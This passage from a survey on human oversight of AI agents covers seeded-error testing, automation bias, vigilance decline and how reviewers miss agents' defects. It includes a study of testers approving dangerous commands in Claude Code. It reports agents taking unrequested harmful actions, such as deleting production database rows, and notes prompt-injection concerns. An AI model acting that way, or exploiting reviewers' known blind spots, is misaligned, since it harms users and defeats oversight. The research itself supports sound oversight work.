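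Seeds measure ordinary behaviour only if the reviewer doesn't know which edits are seeded or when to expect one. Reviewers can know that seeds exist, which would be hard to hide from professionals for long. Seeds should arrive at random, with the same kind of log and agent's report as any other edit. The organiser also needs some edits that an expert has verified as correct, because f can't be measured without them.

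Seeded errors take more care to remove from a technical model than from airport screening, because they change the actual file. At an airport, the planted weapon exists only in an image. The organiser should plant the error in a copy of the model, keep the clean version and block the release of results until the clean version is back in place, even if the reviewer caught the error. The agent must also continue from the clean version, or it will build on the error.

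Small tests measure a reviewer's catch rate imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate is roughly 30 to 70 percent. Someone who catches all 20 could still have a true rate of about 84 percent. With 100 caught of 200, the interval narrows to 43 to 57 percent, but at half an hour per review, those 200 errors take 100 hours of expert time. Most teams will have to pool results across reviewers and settle for telling a good review from a very poor one.

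Estimates of c and f also make the approval rate informative. Rearranging the formula for A gives

p = (1 − A − f)/(c − f),

where A leaves out the planted edits. For the second firm this is (0.03 − 0.013)/(0.136 − 0.013), or about 0.14. The firm could learn from its own records that one edit in seven is wrong. The closer c is to f, the less reliable the estimate becomes, and if they are equal the reviewer's decisions contain no information about p at all.

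### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have the longest experience with this method. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it is used to measure how many threats each screener detects and to keep screeners alert by making threats more frequent and giving them feedback. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

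At the airport in the study, screeners detected 88 percent of the planted threats. That figure probably overstates how many real threats they would find. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34 percent unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65 percent for threats among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for threats inside bags. Still, screeners who do well on planted threats also do better on a certification test, so the detection rate is more reliable for comparing screeners than for estimating how many threats they miss.

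Someone also has to collect the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some American airports had failed to submit their screeners' test data between 2009 and 2014. It recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gather complete results and analyse them nationally.

The evidence that planted targets keep people alert is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into a long search for rare ones. Participants then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cells for cancer found that the bursts also improved sensitivity.

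Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, were less successful in their attempt to make one reader with planted targets outperform two readers without them. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. In a simulated search for tumours, hits rose and false alarms almost tripled, but the ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. The participants were mostly students and had been told about the planted targets.

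Seeds therefore seem mainly to lower the reviewer's criterion for reporting an error. That would help a reviewer like the one at the second firm, who almost never rejects anything, but only if colleagues can tolerate the extra false alarms. The type of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it mostly confirmed that nothing was there. In the bursts, participants received feedback only while targets were common. An organiser who wants alert reviewers should probably tell them how they did on the seeds without congratulating them on every correct approval.

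### Seeded errors for agent oversight

Two reports from 2026 propose planting known errors to test the people who oversee agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend adding known bad outputs to the stream of approvals and tracking how many the reviewers detect. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose two measures for companies whose agents do AI research. One is the share of planted flaws that get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers, and the other is the share of deliberately flawed proposals that human decision-makers override. They cite precedents in airports and in clinical laboratories, where staff must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They report no public test of this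 kind on human reviewers at AI companies, so the case for planting errors in agents' work still rests on experience in other fields.

One objection to planting errors is that reviewers will learn to look for them and ignore other errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues share this worry about security screeners, who could look for the visual flaws of a projected image instead of for weapons. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

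It helps to make seeded errors so similar to real ones that reviewers look for both at once. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which planting a water bottle as a target in 44 percent of bags did not help people find a rare gun, while planting tools frequently did help them find a rare tool. Seeded errors also need replacing once reviewers learn to spot them. According to *Covert Testing*, an older TSA web page, testers who try to smuggle objects past screeners start again with harder methods once officers consistently discover the current ones.

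An organiser can also check whether reviewers are looking only for planted errors by having someone recheck a random sample of approved edits. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the planted errors but the sample contains many other errors, the planted ones are too easy to recognise.

The catch rate for seeded errors covers only known kinds of error, because nobody can plant an error that nobody has thought of. In the SINTEF reservoir study, for example, an organiser working from the agent's log would have overlooked the default compressibility.

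### Time, overrides and confidence

Many teams will find seeding errors too much work and will look at records they already have. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers spend and how often they override the agent, in addition to seeding errors, but on their own these numbers are weak evidence of whether review is working.

Review time is useful mainly for identifying approvals that were too fast. If someone approves an edit before the changed model has finished loading, they haven't examined it. Longer times are much harder to interpret. Forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but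 their accuracy barely changed. A manager who saw only the times could have wrongly concluded that the participants had become more skilled or less careful.

The override rate is one minus the approval rate, so it has the same weakness. If it doubles, the agent may have got worse, or the reviewer may have become better at spotting errors or more suspicious. The reasons for each rejection are more informative than the number of rejections. "The top face is free to slide" shows that the reviewer looked at the boundary conditions, while "please try again" shows very little.

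Stated confidence is the weakest of the three, because a reviewer who can't see an error has no reason to feel unsure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

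## Why repeated approvals become automatic

People who approve one request after another tend to check each one less closely. Psychologists have described four mechanisms that can cause this: automation bias, complacency, the decline of vigilance over time and the tendency to miss rare targets. They often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another. A rest break, for example, can restore a tired reviewer's alertness without changing how much they trust the agent.

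### Automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the founding experiments on automation bias. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with their aircraft's symbol, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

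The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction for another six events, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled well and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. This improves a pilot's average score but is bad for a reviewer, whose job is to catch the machine's errors.

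The obvious remedies mostly failed. In a second experiment with 144 students, working in pairs, seeing the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and being told they must verify each one made no reliable difference. Teaching students about automation bias helped somewhat. They followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. An "are you sure?" box in an engineering program would therefore probably achieve little, although experts may differ from students.

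### Complacency under reliable automation

Automation bias concerns how a person acts on a particular recommendation, while complacency concerns how closely they monitor the system. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An engineer who answers email while an agent builds a model is in this position.

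After the agent has worked well for a while, the engineer checks it less often and gives more attention to email. Any silent error the engineer then misses looks like another success, which makes the agent seem even more reliable. Similarly, the students in Skitka's study who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

A run of correct edits is also weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If 6 percent of an agent's edits were wrong, a run of 50 correct edits would occur about one time in 22 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). Such a run therefore suggests only that the error rate is below about 6 percent, and 6 percent would be high for engineering work. The evidence is even weaker if the reviewer only glanced at the edits, because some errors may have been missed.

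### The decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1 percent of its steps.

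According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15. The decline tends to be steeper when events come quickly.

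A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone call after an hour, encouraging participants to try harder, also restored it for a time, or at least sharply improved it. Warning participants to expect more signals at a certain point had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* treats the call as a useful interruption and says that merely urging people to be attentive did not help.

Tiredness may be only part of the cause. The same review describes how the psychologist A. Craig analyzed 30 published studies and found that participants usually start by expecting too many signals. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer and so miss more of the real ones.

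These findings apply better to someone who watches an agent's commands go by for an hour than to an expert who opens three finished edits a day. Complexity may also matter. In some experiments, people who monitored between six and 36 sources at once for several hours showed little or no decline, but they missed many signals from the start. Someone reviewing a complicated model might likewise stay attentive and still miss errors.

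### Missing what rarely appears

People miss rare targets even when they have not been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

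People can be much worse at spotting rare kinds of target than common ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer of technical models may therefore be good at catching unit mistakes, which turn up regularly, but bad at catching a particular wrong default that turns up once in several years.

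Researchers disagree about why this happens. After many images without a target, people answer "nothing there" sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many missed targets to this haste and reports that they are easy to reduce by letting people correct their last answer. If this applies to model review, giving reviewers a short time to withdraw an approval might catch some errors.

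*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in either 10 or 50 percent of them. After one in four displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on accuracy. If this is right, rare errors are hard to catch partly because looking for them is dull. But the experiment could not control when people's minds wandered, so it does not firmly establish that mind wandering caused the misses.

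### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large test of how people approve the actions of a real agent. Claude Code is a programming agent that asks its user for permission before many kinds of action. Its "auto mode" replaces most of these requests with a classifier that automatically blocks actions it flags as dangerous and allows the rest.

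A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what the testers thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how often each combination of decisions occurred.

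| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because they stopped just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A reviewer who had to approve every command from a SimuLean agent could reach 50 prompts by the end of one small model.

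Declining vigilance, complacency, the rarity of dangerous commands or differences between testers could each explain this fall. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, and may have been careless from the start.

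Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or they may have seen no reason to worry, because a bad command in the study's environment could not harm their own projects. Programmers might be more careful with their own files.

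It is also hard to say whether experts reviewing technical models would catch errors more or less often than the 13.6 percent suggests. Anyone who understands commands can spot a dangerous one by reading the prompt, but a command that enters a machine's mean time as a rate looks like any other to someone who doesn't know the machine. Experts reviewing their own models have more knowledge and more at stake than the testers had, but the errors are harder to see.

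The published results also omit how often testers rejected harmless commands, so they don't show how well testers could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. In an earlier evaluation described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

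Anthropic published the August study to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This motive may have influenced the choice of comparison, though it is no reason to doubt the counts. The study compares the classifier with people who click through prompts. In the earlier post, Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

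In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant requests for confirmation do not make people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. Willison also wants more independent verification of the company's safety claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads.

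### What users do on their own projects

Anthropic also has data from ordinary users rather than paid testers. They approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but we can't tell from that figure alone how carefully they review them. Many also avoid the prompts altogether. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. 62 percent have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

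Claude Code users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts. They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they don't simply approve whatever it shows them. But they may reject a plan without having found an error in it. They may have changed their minds or wanted something added, like the MathWorks engineer who sent back a brake simulation plan to include the moving car. Users know better than anyone whether a plan matches what they want, but many may find it harder to judge whether the command in a permission prompt is safe.

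Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

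These users had real work to lose, so the failure of manual approval is probably not just a product of the test environment. The comparison between the modes is less reliable because users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because their work is risky. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use.

### When it is reasonable not to check

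Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, users who approve without reading may be making good use of limited attention. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that people's errors with automation may come from complex decisions under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation.

Suppose a careful check takes 20 seconds, one command in 10,000 would do damage, and the check catches half of the damaging ones. A user would have to check 20,000 commands, which is about 111 hours of work, to prevent one accident. This is a waste of time if the accident is a lost scratch file, but well worth it if the accident is a lost production database. In general, a check is worth making if

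p × c × L > t,

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the probability that the check catches a wrong one, L is the loss from an error and t is the cost of the check, with L and t in the same units.

Skipping checks is much harder to justify for edits to technical models, because errors are more common. Suppose a review takes half an hour and catches half of the wrong edits. Reviewers then need about 33 hours to catch one error if 3 percent of edits are wrong, but only about seven if 14 percent are. An undetected error in a part about to go into production can easily cost more than seven hours of review, though an error in a rough sketch usually won't.

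A reviewer who skips a check saves the half hour, but any resulting loss may fall on a colleague or a customer. Even when skipping the check is reasonable, the approval is a rubber stamp, so nobody should later count it as evidence that the edit is sound.

Skitka's results are hard to explain as students sensibly saving effort. The students underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82 percent of its instructions were right when 94 percent were. They could also check an instruction by looking at a gauge or map they knew to be accurate, on the same screen, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. Checking took some attention away from the joystick task, but probably only a little.

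### Evidence that would separate the two

People who ration their attention sensibly should check more carefully when an error would do more harm, even if errors are no more common. An experiment could plant the same wrong load in two models, one for a rough comparison of ideas and one for a bracket about to go into production. Catching the error equally rarely in both would suggest bias, provided reviewers knew what each model was for. Sensible reviewers should also check more when checking takes less effort, for instance when the software shows the old and new values side by side.

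Records of what reviewers opened would also help explain why they approved a faulty edit. A reviewer who never opened the boundary conditions may have decided they weren't worth the time. But saving effort is a poor explanation if the reviewer opened them, had the wrong value in view and still approved the edit, because the reviewer had already spent the time.

The evidence so far suggests that lack of effort is only part of the explanation. Users who approve commands with little checking but reject many plans seem to focus their attention where they think it matters. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivated people miss fewer rare targets, so some of the misses must come from people making less effort than they could have. But Skitka's students kept following wrong instructions despite a label saying to verify each one.

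The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study fits both explanations, because fifty harmless prompts are tiring and also give testers good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. To separate these causes, researchers could give some testers a break after 50 prompts and truthfully tell others that dangerous commands are about to become more common. A break doesn't change how common dangerous commands are, so if it restored the catch rate, as it did with Mackworth's clock, tiredness would be the likelier cause. If only the warning helped, testers had probably become less careful because they had learned to expect harmless commands.

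## What reviewers find and miss when they do look

People miss many errors even when they are looking for them. In experiments, one person typically finds half to two thirds of the errors in a spreadsheet and a smaller share of those in program code. Spreadsheets resemble technical models more than code does, since engineers often use them for calculations such as beam sizing, but the spreadsheets in these experiments mostly covered accounts and budgets.

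### Catch rates for work made by people

*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) gave 30 accountants and 30 business students six small spreadsheets with up to two planted errors in each. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but participants found only about 55 percent of them. *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) asked 113 business students to find eight errors on a single page, and they found about half. Being able to see the formulas behind the numbers made no noticeable difference. Students who worked from a printout found more errors than those who worked on a screen, but took longer.

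*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that reviewers caught an average of 60 percent of errors across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. A single reviewer of program code usually catches 20 to 40 percent.

Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than real ones, so *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that students had made themselves. Other students each checked one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained errors, and they found 56 percent of the errors overall. Real errors were therefore about as hard to find as planted ones.

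Experts might do better than these figures suggest. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* points out that participants in most laboratory studies had no training in finding errors. But they also had small spreadsheets and no other work to distract them.

More reviewers find more errors. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent. No group found an error that all its members had missed alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Three colleagues who review a model separately and combine their lists could therefore probably find as many errors as a group that also meets.

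Each student missed 37 percent of the errors. If every error were equally hard to find, three students would all miss a given error only about 5 percent of the time (0.37³), so together they would find about 95 percent. The table compares this calculation with three results. The second row is from Bishop and McDaid's *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), which combined individual results instead of forming real groups. The last row is from an experiment on program code by Johnson and Tjahjono, which Panko describes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007).

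| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Three, if all errors were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, Panko's students | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Spreadsheet, Bishop and McDaid's students | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Program code, Johnson and Tjahjono | 23% | 44% | 54% |

Three reviewers find fewer errors than the calculation predicts because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a model has equal numbers of easy and hard errors, and each reviewer finds 95 percent of the easy ones and 31 percent of the hard ones. One reviewer then finds 63 percent of all errors. Three reviewers together find almost all the easy errors but only 67 percent of the hard ones, or about 84 percent of the total, which is very close to Panko's result. If only one reviewer in 20 would notice an error, three reviewers will all miss it 86 percent of the time.

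### The errors people miss most

The experiment with the widest range of errors comes from a 2004 master's thesis by Warren Anderson, whose results Aurigemma and Panko reproduce. Anderson asked 65 people, with an average of nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience, to look for 15 planted errors. They found 37 percent. More than half noticed when a sum covered the wrong range of cells. Only 15 percent noticed a number stored as text, which can look like any other number but may be left out of a sum. Only 6 percent noticed an error in a formula that looks up values in a table.

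In their own experiment, Aurigemma and Panko distinguished planning errors, in which someone has the wrong idea of what to calculate, from execution errors, in which they have the right idea but mistype it. Reviewers found 69 percent of the execution errors and 48 percent of the planning errors, which were far more common. Planning errors are harder to see because the formula does what its author intended. The factory agents that stopped a station for a break but did not stop its operator made a planning error.

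Omissions are reputed to be the hardest errors to catch, and Panko writes that people rarely detect them. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) cites a study by Allwood in which students solving mathematical problems noticed 83 percent of their slips in carrying out a calculation but none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps were 9 percent of the students' errors and 29 percent of those that remained at the end.

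But Allwood's students were correcting their own work as they went, not reviewing someone else's. In Anderson's experiment, the error people found most often, at 58 percent, was a formula that left out a variable. Reviewers can probably notice an omission if something they can see points to it, such as a column of data that no formula uses. If a cost is missing from the whole spreadsheet, or a setting such as the oil's compressibility never appears in the agent's report, they have to think of it themselves.

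Reviewers can also look at an error and miss it. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells 13 professionals and 34 students opened while correcting a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. Professionals corrected 72 percent and students 58 percent, and people who opened more cells tended to correct more errors. One formula gave a warning when spending exceeded 7,000, although a note on the spreadsheet set the limit at 70,000. Nearly all the professionals opened this formula exactly twice, but only 38 percent corrected it, compared with 58 percent of the students. Bishop and McDaid suspect the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't read the number carefully.

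Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Thirty-eight percent of the professionals corrected it, and another 46 percent noticed the error but replaced the formula with a different wrong one. A reviewer who rightly objects to an edit can therefore still leave the model wrong.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find errors in an agent's work. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks. In each task, an agent wrote a function directly into the file. The participant could read the function, change it, run it on examples and question the agent. The function had to pass an automatic check before the participant could hand it over.

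The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it was wrong and failed the check, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect but passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved the defect in 28 (39 percent) of the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and a recorded outcome. Approval fatigue probably doesn't explain the misses, since nobody had more than six tasks and participants did better in the second half. The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved 75 percent of the defects in a billing task, but only 8 percent in a task about merging overlapping classes in a timetable. In the timetable task, the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the program also merged classes that ran back to back.

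Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people use such scales differently.

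Participants took 10.8 minutes on average for tasks where they resolved a defect, compared with 5.8 minutes for tasks where they missed one. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have been enough to find the missed ones. Participants who resolved a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62 percent, compared with about 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

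Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. A participant who ran the supplied example again, or asked the agent to check its work, could easily miss this. Testing a cancelled charge was more sensible, because the program could well have mishandled it, but that test would pass. A charge of $50 followed by a refund of $50 would expose the defect, because the program would show a balance of $50 instead of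 zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
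| **Missed or unresolved** | **43** |
| Resolved it after a test or question aimed at a specific risk | 26 |
| Resolved it in another way | 2 |
| **Resolved** | **28** |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never checked the code for any specific error. When participants produced evidence of the defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. The hard part was thinking of the right test, though people who think of it probably also know what result to expect.

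Participants learned how their first three solutions had done before they began the other three. In the second round they resolved 51 percent of the silent defects, up from 28 percent in the first. They checked beyond the required minimum in about 92 percent of tasks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54 percent of tasks in the second round, up from 31 percent. Their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped them choose better tests, or they may have improved with practice.

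A visible failure may also have made participants briefly more careful. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 (9.1 percent) when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The low stakes may also have affected the results. One participant said the tasks did not seem important enough to deserve more effort. Programmers who had to maintain the code might check it more carefully, but they would also have far more of it to check.

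### Experts judging an AI's ratings

Experts in another field did about as well at finding an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI system's ratings and reasons, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI ratings with wrong ones and, after discarding unclear cases, counted 26 planted errors. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its ratings.

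The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings, a weak sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off, the largest error possible on a five-point scale.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 17 percent of them when the AI was right and 21 percent when it was wrong. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI rating without changing their own. But a wrong AI rating gives an expert no reason to change a rating that was already sound. The experiment doesn't show whether these experts would have blocked the AI's wrong ratings, because they never had to accept or reject them.

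The AI also found an error that all 12 experts had missed. One video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and the experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them said they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

### Shortcuts in everyday work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they supervise programming agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some developers read every line an agent wrote for important software but let it run freely on prototypes. They rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed the result afterwards.

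Developers found this review difficult because there was a lot of code and they had not written it. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Because an agent that fixes one thing may change others, developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix.

To cope, they used four shortcuts. The first was to judge the agent's plan and assume the agent had followed it. The second was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which would have missed every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me*. The third and fourth were to skim the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function or a missing file, but probably not a value of 7,000 that should be 70,000.

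The last shortcut was to trust the agent on subjects the developers didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake, and the SimuLean agents often did.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Their interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers they interviewed mostly gave their agents small tasks, and reading every line becomes less practical as tasks get longer.

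### What carries over to technical models

A reviewer who runs a test has to know the right answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants could work it out in their heads. Panko warns that a complex spreadsheet usually has no independent answer to compare with, because nobody has done the calculation any other way. The same is true of many simulations.

Reviewers can check special cases with a known answer. For example, a bracket that starts free of stress should stay that way under no load, and a factory with no orders should have no queues. But these tests may miss errors, like testing a cancelled charge in the billing task. If the agent has applied a demand increase twice, the factory model will still show no queues when demand is zero.

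Tests of a technical model can also take much longer. The programmers could run an example almost immediately and try another if it showed nothing. If each simulation takes three hours, many reviewers will stop after the first. They can sometimes run a faster version, with larger elements or a shorter simulated period. This would still reveal a part that slides because nothing holds it, but not an error that appears only with fine elements or late in a long simulation.

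Reviewers can instead read the model without running it, but this is also slow. Aurigemma and Panko put the limit for careful code inspection at 100 to 200 lines an hour, and people who go faster find far fewer errors. At that rate, the 193-line script for a simple cube would take one to two hours. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), students in Panko's experiment needed about 45 minutes for a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas, and did worse on the longer formulas. An edit may change only a few lines, but the reviewer still has to check that nothing else has changed.

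Reviewers of technical models may also see fewer failures, because agents usually repair crashes themselves. If seeing a failure makes people more careful, these repairs remove a useful warning. Telling reviewers about the failed attempts might restore it, though *Looks Fine to Me* suggests the effect would fade quickly.

Nobody has directly measured how often reviewers catch errors in agents' edits to technical models. It seems reasonable to guess that an attentive expert catches about half the errors in a small edit when everything relevant to it is visible. The rate is probably much lower for errors that show up only in a long run of the model or that depend on a fact missing from the screen.

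## What domain expertise adds and how it is lost

Experts can often tell that an answer is wrong without anyone warning them, so they should be harder to mislead than students or crowd workers. The evidence mostly supports this, but wrong advice still misleads many experts. Their advantage may also shrink if an agent takes over the work that made them experts.

### Who follows wrong advice

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments in which an AI system advised people on a decision. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to do things like predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant training on tasks unlike their real work. Where domain experts did a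 realistic task, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

This doesn't show that the experts' knowledge protected them, because they also had a reason to care about the task, while crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that missing incentives explain much of the bias. An engineer who approves a colleague's edit at the end of a long day has the knowledge to review it but may lack the incentive to do so carefully.

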